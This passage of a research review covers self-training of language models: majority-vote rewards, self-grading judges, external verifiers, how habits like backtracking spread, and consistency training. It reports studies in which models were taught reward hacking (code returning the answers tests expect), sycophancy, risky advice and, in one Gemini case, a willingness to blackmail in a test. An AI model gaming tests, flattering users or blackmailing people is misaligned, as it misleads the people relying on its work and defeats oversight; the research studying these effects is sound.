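Wang and colleagues tried ordinary majority-vote training on 30 combinations of model and test, and measured accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. Accuracy rose in 23 combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. The two models that started strongest improved on all six tests. But a reasonable starting score doesn't guarantee improvement, since one of the smaller models fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on a set of mathematics questions.

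The risk also depends on the questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder questions. They also found that training a small model by voting on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth lowered its accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent.

Training on correct answers also makes a model more consistent, so a rise in agreement alone does not prove that mistakes are becoming entrenched. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training on votes with training on correct answers, using AIME 2024. With votes, agreement rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

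Training on answers chosen by vote raised the model's score from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent, while training on correct answers raised it to 62.7. That gap exaggerates how much worse voting is, because the model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems and could have memorised the correct answers. One version of the researchers' remedy, which includes giving less weight to questions that get very few distinct answers from the model, raised the average score on three tests only from 51.6 to 53.3 per cent.

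### Why wrong votes can cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that a wrong label on one question also affects the model's answers to other questions, an effect missing from the voting example, which treats each question separately. Training adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question.

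Wrong labels therefore do lasting damage only if they push the weights in a common direction. Treat each question's push as an arrow of length s, and let ρ be the average alignment between pairs of arrows, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. For B questions, the length L of the combined arrow satisfies

L² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With 256 arrows of length 1 and no alignment, the total has a length of 16. With an alignment of 0.022, about what the researchers measured for correct labels on questions where the majority was right, the total is 41. Voting errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, similar to that of random rewards. Even if all 256 questions contained such an error, the total would be only about 17. As batches grow, the correct signal increasingly outweighs the errors.

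In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82 per cent of them, because the training signal from the other questions outweighed the signal from the wrong label.

The researchers also compared the overall direction of training on votes with that of training on correct labels. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means training on votes moves the model away from where correct labels would take it. For majority voting, the score was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. They then corrupted correct labels, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

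| Labels (Qwen3-1.7B) | Share of rewards wrong | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from estimation error. Random mistakes make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. If a fraction ε of the labels flips, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so 30 per cent random errors leaves 40 per cent of the correct update. If the same number of mistakes follow a shared rule, the update reverses direction.

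Training on its own majority votes can teach a model to favour correct answers that it did not favour before. Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 training steps of voting on other problems, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as would change by chance with fresh samples. Of the hard problems where the majority answer was right at first, 4.4 per cent ended with a wrong one.

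The result holds only if a model's mistakes are specific to individual questions. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up. The collapses on 30 repeated problems fit the second condition.

Reasoning habits are also likely to break the condition, because a habit such as preferring assured-sounding answers can influence every question in the same way, whereas a wrong date affects only one. Rewards based on confidence fell short of a perfect direction score. Zhao and colleagues' confidence reward scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length, although the corrected reward scored only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. The Olmo 3 preference pairs may also share a direction, since every Qwen pair contrasted the same two models.

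The evidence also covers only short training runs. The researchers trained one Qwen model for about 20 steps, with two runs per type of reward, whereas the collapse on DAPO began hundreds of steps later. Over nine of the roughly 20 steps, the voting errors were already building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Qwen models are also known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

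Correct labels also worked better than voting. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on 500 mathematics problems from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while correct labels had raised it to 84.5 per cent. Voting helped mostly by making a single answer more likely to match the majority answer the model already had.

Even as accuracy rose in these runs, the model became more confident in wrong majority answers. At the start, the share of answers that matched the majority vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on its own votes, but stayed at 9 or 10 when it trained on correct labels. By this report's definition, the growth under voting is amplification of self-confirmation.

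Wilson and colleagues also found that frozen labels delivered far less of the correct update than fresh votes, though they were nearly as accurate. This is compatible with the success of frozen labels in preventing collapse, because they can make each step less useful and still keep a long run stable. The small advantage that Yu and colleagues measured suggests that these two effects roughly offset each other.

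### Models as judges of their own work

Voting works only when software can check whether two answers are the same. For essays or advice, a developer can instead ask the model to compare its own answers. In self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained to favour the highest-scoring ones.

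A model that grades its own answers may prefer its own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. Stronger recognition went with stronger favouritism, and fine-tuning increased both.

A model may also rank its answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, separates this from bias by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. A model that ranks its own answer first shows a bias of two places if the other models rank that answer third on average, and no bias if they all rank it first too.

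Not all models favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. Training a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove the bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B both rated their own answers as better more often than reference judgements did.

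These studies measured each model at a single point in its development, so they don't show whether self-preference grows over rounds of self-rewarding training. The fine-tuning result from 2024 suggests that training can strengthen it, but it wouldn't necessarily grow with each round. If a judge adds one point to every answer it wrote, and it wrote all the candidates, their ranking stays the same. Self-preference affects the choice when the pool also contains other models' answers, or when the judge favours its most typical answers over its unusual ones. Favouring typical answers would work much like a vote, since those are the answers the model gives most often.

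There is less evidence about self-rewarding than about voting. Yu et al. note that few results show that it consistently improves performance on complex reasoning. Self-grading is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. tested rewards based on self-verification and found sustained improvement without the collapse they saw with rewards based on votes and confidence, though they call the evidence preliminary.

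### Checks from outside the model

A check that does not depend on the model's own judgments can stop it from entrenching its mistakes. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic tasks, where a program can verify every answer. A model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had been trained on only a fiftieth as much data. Selecting the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect verifier could also help. The new model began to outperform the generator when verification quality reached around 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect verification).

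Liao and colleagues added outside checks to majority voting. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it, and an answer that matches the program's result gets five votes instead of one. If three of five solutions give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and only one of those two passes the check, the right answer wins by six votes to three.

This method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. One small mathematics model scored 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 after ordinary voting and 7.7 before training. Many of the other gains were only one to four points, within the variation between runs, so the consistent wins are stronger evidence than any single result. On the logic puzzles where voting had lowered accuracy, checks by a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent.

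The second model did not need to be better at mathematics. Two of the models kept most of the gain when they checked their own solutions by running code, but the small mathematics model kept only about a fifth. This suggests much of the useful information came from running the code.

In one test, only 73 per cent of the checker's verdicts were right, and giving verified answers extra votes worked better than discarding every unverified one. With a weaker checker that could barely write code, the labels became less stable than in ordinary voting.

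Over many rounds, an imperfect verifier can also pull models towards its own errors. Yi and colleagues analyse this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using a model that learns the slope of a line. The verifier has its own estimate of the slope and accepts a generated example only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Each new model trains on the accepted examples, so its slope moves towards the verifier's estimate.

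Suppose the true slope is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate is 2.2. A model that starts at 3.0 improves until it levels off at 2.2. A model that starts at 1.5 improves as it approaches 2.0, then gets worse as it continues to 2.2. A model that starts at 1.9 finishes with twice its original error. A stricter verifier changes how fast the models move, but they still end at 2.2.

In the early rounds, filtering also removes much of the random error that a model picks up from limited data, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues showed this with an image generator that had learned handwritten digits from 500 examples. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered images, it produced digits that looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 examples. Without the filter, its images deteriorated badly. The theorem covers only linear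 regression, but the researchers report a similar pattern in a small language model that learned to summarise news.

The verifier here plays the same role as the shared prior in iterated learning. If the verifier is a frozen copy of the model, its estimate is the model's own starting point, so it could keep the model from drifting away from that point but could not correct mistakes the model started with.

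## Do useful habits such as checking and backtracking spread as well?

Most of the habits that grew in the experiments so far were faults. But reinforcement learning can also amplify useful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, if the model already sometimes uses them and they help it earn rewards. Distillation is less reliable, because a student can copy the wording of a teacher's checks without learning how to check.

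### Four habits in a number puzzle

In the puzzle Countdown, a player uses basic arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Countdown to compare two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30.

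The researchers looked for four habits in the models' working: verification (checking a result), backtracking (explicitly dropping an approach that has failed), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed little of either throughout.

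To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used chosen habits, a step they call priming. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone did not help.

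Priming Llama worked equally well when every example reached a wrong answer. The examples could still show it how to check its work and try again, and later training rewarded the attempts that succeeded. Correctness therefore mattered less in the priming examples than in the reward, which, unlike a majority vote, did not depend on which answer the model gave most often.

After priming had taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common but subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. The model was learning from its own attempts, so it amplified two of its own useful habits. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming examples combined just one of them with backtracking. Whether a habit becomes more or less common evidently depends partly on which other habits the model can use instead.

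Models can also learn the habits from model-written text about mathematics in general. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages that were rich in the four habits, then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown. A version of Llama trained on the same amount of rewritten text, but with few of the habits in it, improved only a little.

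### Why a reward needs something to work with

Suppose a model checks its work in 1 per cent of its attempts, and is right 40 per cent of the time when it checks and 20 per cent when it doesn't. In each round, it learns to reproduce the mix of checked and unchecked work in its own correct attempts. The odds of checking then double every round, starting from 1:99. Checking appears in 56 per cent of attempts after seven rounds and 91 per cent after ten. A model that never checks would not pick up the habit this way, because none of its correct attempts would include checking.

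Neural networks rarely give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but a sampled batch of attempts will usually contain no example of a very rare habit, as in model collapse. If an attempt does include a check but fails anyway, training makes checking less likely. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Priming avoids this problem by making the habit common enough for the reward to reinforce.

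### One style takes over

Developers seldom publish all of a model's training data, so it is hard to know what the model had already learned before reinforcement learning. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training small models from scratch on general mathematical text and up to three collections of model-written solutions, each in a recognisable format. GPT-3.5 wrote one collection as code, Mixtral wrote another as code in a different format, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the third in ordinary language. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems.

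In nearly every run, the model came to write almost entirely in one format, usually within a single pass through the problems. One model with 150 million parameters at first wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in Mixtral's format and 28 per cent in GPT-3.5's, but soon used GPT-3.5's for almost all of them. The format that took over was usually the one in which the model had been most accurate at the start.

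The more accurate format did not always take over. When the researchers doubled the amount of Mixtral-written text, the model started with similar shares of the two formats and was still more accurate in GPT-3.5's. But Mixtral's format took over, and the model ended up less accurate than the first one. In a model with a billion parameters, ordinary language took over even though it was the least common format at the start and GPT-3.5's was more accurate. The doubling example can't explain either case, because it assumes that each habit's success rate stays fixed. A format that improves quickly during training could overtake a more accurate one, which may be what happened in the larger model. But that would not explain why the smaller model settled on a format that made it less accurate.

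Features with no obvious use also became uniform. One model, trained only on GPT-3.5's solutions, at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its code but later used one kind consistently. Rewarding correct answers can evidently spread any habit that tends to accompany them, even one that doesn't help.

The narrowing also had a drawback. In one run, single-attempt accuracy rose, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some solutions in ordinary language and kept that share stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy. The shift was also mild when the researchers restarted from the original model in each round and fine-tuned it on correct solutions, although this method raised accuracy less.

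### Learning to check, or learning to write "wait"

A distilled student learns from its teacher's written reasoning, called traces, rather than from rewards for its own attempts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a student learns from traces by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct ones from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeating the training with altered traces. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

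| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

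Wrong answers and missing keywords lowered the score only slightly, while shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit. The small differences are uncertain, since removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the score more than removing half. The large differences are clearer, although shuffling disrupts the whole argument, not only its checks.

The students trained on broken traces still learned to use words associated with checking. After training on shuffled traces, more than 92 per cent of the student's answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as the starting model but was less accurate.

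These results seem to conflict with the experiment described earlier, in which a model lost much of its accuracy after training on confident answers it had written while it could see the solution. The difference is probably that Li and colleagues removed words from finished reasoning, which still contained the wrong turns and the new attempts that followed. Answers written with the solution in view would have had few wrong turns to recover from.

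Discouraging a model from using words that express uncertainty as it reasons may also stop it from checking its work. When Kim and colleagues penalised ten such words during reinforcement learning, even in correct answers, the model's answers became shorter and less accurate. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, models trained on answers written without doubt corrected themselves less often and also lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent.

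Checking can improve a model's reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined steps that reasoning models had corrected themselves, and found that 64 per cent were right before the correction and 84 per cent afterwards. Of the corrected versions, 20 per cent contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5 per cent of the originals.

### When the teacher's text contains few checks

Distillation can also make a habit much rarer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, the model used backtracking phrases in every trace. The teacher, Kimi K3, used them in 11 per cent of the traces it wrote for the student, perhaps because the researchers had asked for concise traces and shown it the correct product. After distillation, the student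 used them in 13 per cent of its traces.

The student next trained on its own correct answers, then on preference pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. The share of traces with backtracking phrases rose only to 15 per cent. The student had copied the habits in its training text, and self-training hardly amplified the backtracking that remained. Accuracy rose from 1.2 per cent at the start to 31.0 per cent after distillation and 42.8 per cent after self-training, so the model learned the task well without much visible backtracking.

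However, the distilled student did not learn to reconsider usefully. Instructing it to consider alternatives made it backtrack about 2.4 times as often without improving its accuracy. When a user told the model its answer was wrong, it abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its right answers but corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones.

This weakness grew in the last stage, preference training. Before it, telling the model it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 11 per cent compared with neutrally asking it to review its answer. Afterwards, the drop was 22 per cent. An earlier version of the model had written both answers in every preference pair, so by this report's definition the training amplified capitulation, while backtracking barely changed. The researchers ran each stage only once.

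### Teachers' marks on their students

Student models pick up a teacher's surface style more reliably than its skill at checking. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used conversational words and logical connectors much as its teacher did.

That style can last through later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) identify a student's teacher from recurring grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. They examined 12 public models descended from two students of R1, ten of which had been trained further with rewards or self-play but no new text from R1. On each of four sets of prompts, the method picked R1 as the teacher of all 12 and correctly ruled it out for the two models that had never learned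 from it. The researchers also followed models through training and found that the patterns appeared during distillation and remained detectable afterwards. However, these patterns only indicate where a model's text came from, not whether the model checks its work.

Records of what coding agents do show habits more directly. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten agents on software repair tasks. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was a student trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The study measured how much the agents' patterns of action differed, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. The student and teacher were 0.25 apart, while different generations of the same model family were about 0.52 apart.

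The student used every type of action its teacher did, but relied more heavily on a few of them. The entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing from about a quarter fewer equally common actions. One checking habit, creating a file and immediately running a test, did carry over. It was the most distinctive sequence for both agents, making up 2.9 per cent of the teacher's pairs of consecutive actions and 2.3 per cent of the student's. The student seems to have copied the habit with a slight loss, but the comparison covers only one teacher and one student, and they attempted different numbers of tasks.

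Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help students succeed. The evidence is slight, since the student's successful attempts shared 20.4 per cent of the teacher's tool-use patterns, compared with 19.3 per cent for its failed attempts.

### Can a model check too much?

Long reasoning is useful if a model saves it for hard problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to solve the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for six students distilled from it, compared with 0.53 for the same six models without distillation. The students had learned to reason at about R1's typical length, but they adjusted the length to each problem less well than the undistilled models did.

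The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens as the undistilled models for a given level of accuracy. Hu and colleagues interpret this as fixed inflation that ignores how hard a problem is, but other evidence suggests that students adjust to some extent. The student that Li and colleagues trained on unaltered traces wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500 and 15,900 on the much harder AIME 2024, while the starting model wrote 684 and 825. Hu and colleagues' students were also more accurate on average than the undistilled models (90.0 per cent against 85.7), so some of the extra reasoning may have been useful.

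A model can express less doubt without becoming less accurate. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) compared two kinds of self-distillation, one of which also trained the model on which earlier parts of its reasoning to attend to. The model with this extra training wrote "wait" about half as often as the other (3.58 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 7.42), and its answers were shorter and more accurate. Better use of earlier steps may have made some checks unnecessary.

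Ordinary reinforcement learning can increase or decrease checking. Kim and colleagues rewarded correct answers and found that words linked to uncertainty became more common in a reasoning model distilled from R1, and in Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B started with many more of these words and then used fewer, while its scores stayed largely stable. Late in training in the Countdown experiment, Qwen stopped marking its checks in words and tried one combination after another, so counting words can miss checking that continues in another form.

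None of these experiments shows checking growing round after round until it becomes wasteful. The clearest feedback loop instead reduces how much doubt the model expresses. It occurs in a form of self-distillation where the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the correct solution, and the student learns from the teacher's confident predictions. Kim and colleagues found that the student's answers became shorter and less accurate when the teacher stayed fixed, and that the damage was greater when they slowly updated the teacher to match the student. Each update made the teacher more confident, which taught the student to express even less doubt.

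## Why does the same training strengthen some habits and weaken others?

In the Countdown experiments, the same reinforcement learning made Llama check its work more often and set subgoals less often. Consistency training, which teaches a model to give consistent answers across samples, wordings or formats, has similarly mixed effects. In the most direct comparison, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven training methods on models with four different bad habits. Sycophancy tended to grow, while two of the other habits tended to fade.

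### Four bad habits and seven methods

Africa and Mani first taught open models to misbehave, so that each had a known habit to measure. Some models learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Others learned to give subtly risky financial advice. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. A third group trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. These models went on to confirm wrong answers too. The last group learned a misleading shortcut of rating a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambience.

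The researchers taught each habit five times to each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and once to each of two models with 70 billion parameters. This produced 108 misbehaving models. They then applied the consistency methods to these models separately and compared how often each model misbehaved before and after. Each model trained on its own answers, so a rise in misbehavior counts as amplification.

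Five of the methods produce pseudo-labels for the model to train on:

- Self-confidence: the model writes three answers and keeps the one to which it gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding: the model writes three answers using different sampling methods, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view: the model keeps an answer only if it means the same as the one it gives when reasoning step by step or replying in a structured format.
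- Self-refinement: the model writes a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-rewarding: the model grades its answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the grade attached.

The other two methods pair a plain prompt with a version that adds a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to respond to the misleading version as it does to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activations. The table gives the average change in each habit, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters.

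| Method | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Review shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −1.7 | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view | +4.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | +6.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| BCT | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 |
| ACT | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 |

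Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on the share of runs in which a habit became less common. Including the largest models, this was 25 per cent for sycophancy, 63 per cent for reward hacking, 72 per cent for emergent misalignment and 50 per cent for the review shortcut. They describe the remaining 75 per cent of the sycophancy runs as amplification, although any run with no change would also be in that group. (They report 602 runs in total, but these shares cover 682, apparently because the total includes only half of the BCT and ACT runs.)

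The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with these methods averaged 26 and 28 per cent on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, close to the score expected from guessing among four options. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52 per cent. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop hacking rewards because it can no longer work out how. The comparison is uncertain, though, because another table in the paper gives much lower scores for some models trained with the other methods.

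### When picking the best answer amplifies a habit

Many training methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which might be the model's confidence or a judge's rating. Africa and Mani prove a simple rule for when this amplifies a habit. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the habit:

η(s) = P(habit | score = s)

The best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, because the chance that the best of k independent scores is no higher than t is P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows. So if η(s), the chance that an answer with score s shows the habit, never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the habit as a random one, and adding candidates never shrinks this effect. If η(s) never rises, selection weakens the habit or leaves it unchanged, and if η(s) is flat, selection has no effect on it.

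Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low. Of the high-scoring answers, 30 per cent are overconfident, compared with 10 per cent of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is therefore overconfident 20 per cent of the time. The best of three answers scores high seven times in eight, so it is overconfident 27.5 per cent of the time. With ten candidates the rate is almost 30 per cent, and it can't go higher because only 30 per cent of high-scoring answers are overconfident.

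A developer can use the rule before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking whether the habit becomes more common as scores rise. The rule doesn't settle cases where the habit is most common among answers with middling scores. It also describes only the selected training data, which a student model may not copy exactly.

### Why selection explains little of the result

When Africa and Mani checked this, they found that most habits were about equally common at all scores. Misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of answers. A difference of that size can't explain why diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 28 points. Even if misbehaviour changed steadily by 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest, choosing the best of three candidates would change its rate in the training data by only about 2.5 points,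 because the best of three scores is on average at the 75th percentile instead of the 50th.

The study also varied the number of candidates while training Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned reward hacking. With a single candidate, and therefore no selection, reward hacking fell by 17 per cent under self-confidence, 15 per cent under diverse decoding and 22 per cent under self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, it fell by only 10, 10 and 7 per cent, respectively. With two or four candidates, diverse decoding increased reward hacking.

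The source of the answers seemed to matter more. In another test on the same model, Africa and Mani replaced half of its training answers with answers from a Llama model of the same size that had not learned to hack. Reward hacking fell by 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the replacements. When the replacements came from a much larger Llama model, it fell by only 2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without them. The two figures without replacements should match, so the gap between them gives some idea of the noise. The paper gives the starting rate in these tests as 22.8 per cent, which could not fall by 39 percentage points, so either the changes are relative or that rate is wrong.

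In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. They studied traits that a version of Gemini had acquired in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in an artificial test. For these two traits, replacing the answers to certain small sets of prompts with a different teacher model's answers removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher. Blank and colleagues' failure to filter sycophancy out of Olmo 3's preference data fits the same pattern.

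Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out selection, and they say a full causal account is still missing. Distributional shift can include a change of style, a lower sampling temperature or a different author, and these may not all affect a habit in the same way.

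How common a habit was beforehand doesn't explain the results either. Low-temperature sampling makes a model's most likely behaviour even more common, so we might expect habits above 50 per cent to grow and rarer ones to fade. That happened with sycophancy, which started at an average of 78 per cent and grew, and with emergent misalignment, which started at 18 per cent and faded. But reward hacking started at 76 per cent and usually fell.

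### Training on plain answers

Africa and Mani ran a control with four of the smaller models to separate the effect of the consistency methods from that of self-training in general. Each model wrote one answer per prompt using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, and then trained on these answers. This plain self-training was enough to weaken reward hacking, which fell by an average of 7.1 points, more than it did under three of the five pseudo-label methods.

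Sycophancy barely changed in the control, falling by 0.7 points on average, but it rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selecting answers amplifies sycophancy. The statistical support is weak. When they compared matching runs, only multi-view raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did (p = 0.042), and they did not correct for testing several methods. Sycophancy also fell in only 30 per cent of the control runs, close to the 25 per cent for consistency training. Most of the consistency methods sampled answers at random, while the control did not, so the sampling method could account for some of the difference.

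Selection also doesn't easily explain two of the increases, because self-refinement and self-rewarding, as used in the main experiments, don't choose among answers. Self-refinement rewrites each answer, which is transformation in the sense used for chains of retelling. A model that has learned to confirm what users say might make its draft more agreeable when asked to improve it. Diverse decoding does choose among answers, but it slightly lowered sycophancy.

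Another test used an outside reward model to pick the best answers, as developers often do. Sycophancy rose by only 1.5 points on average, though it fell in just 2 of 20 runs. Reward hacking fell by an average of 6.2 points, about as much as in the control. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a model judging its own work.

### Stable and erratic habits

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens a habit if it appears in much the same form however the question is asked, and weakens it if it appears erratically. Suppose half of a model's answers show a bad habit, and a filter keeps only the answers that match the model's answer in another format. Answers without the habit pass 60 per cent of the time. Answers with the habit will make up 60 per cent of the training data if they pass 90 per cent of the time, but 33 per cent if they pass 30 per cent of the time.

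The researchers compared the answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the same prompts, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer. The divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of confirmation and praise, while reward hacks were much more varied and included repeating one question to inflate a count and trying to guess the test cases.

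This measures stability only indirectly, because it shows how much the answers of two models of different sizes differ, whereas the theory concerns how much one model's answers change across samples or wordings. The tasks may also have caused some of the difference. The sycophancy problems were all about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, while the reward-hacking test covered six kinds of task, so the models had more ways to differ. With only two habits compared, any other difference between them would explain the results equally well.

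In the largest models, at 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the habit stable enough for consistency training to reinforce. They did not measure this, and the ten runs for each habit started from only two models with that habit. If they are right, a habit's stability depends on the model, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new one.

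### Does this happen in ordinary models?

Africa and Mani trained the models to be sycophantic beforehand, and much of the later increase in sycophancy came from one model. The five pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase across all five smaller models was 4.1 points. If each model contributed about the same number of runs, as the design implies, sycophancy in the other three rose by an average of only about 0.3 points.

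The researchers conclude that standard instruction tuning protects a model from this effect. They base this mainly on the two versions of Llama. Two of the other three models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, appear to be base models too, so lacking instruction tuning doesn't seem to be enough to produce a large rise.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) found that the consistency training methods BCT and ACT also helped ordinary models resist sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. BCT protected better against jailbreaks, while ACT had almost no effect on how often models refused harmless requests.

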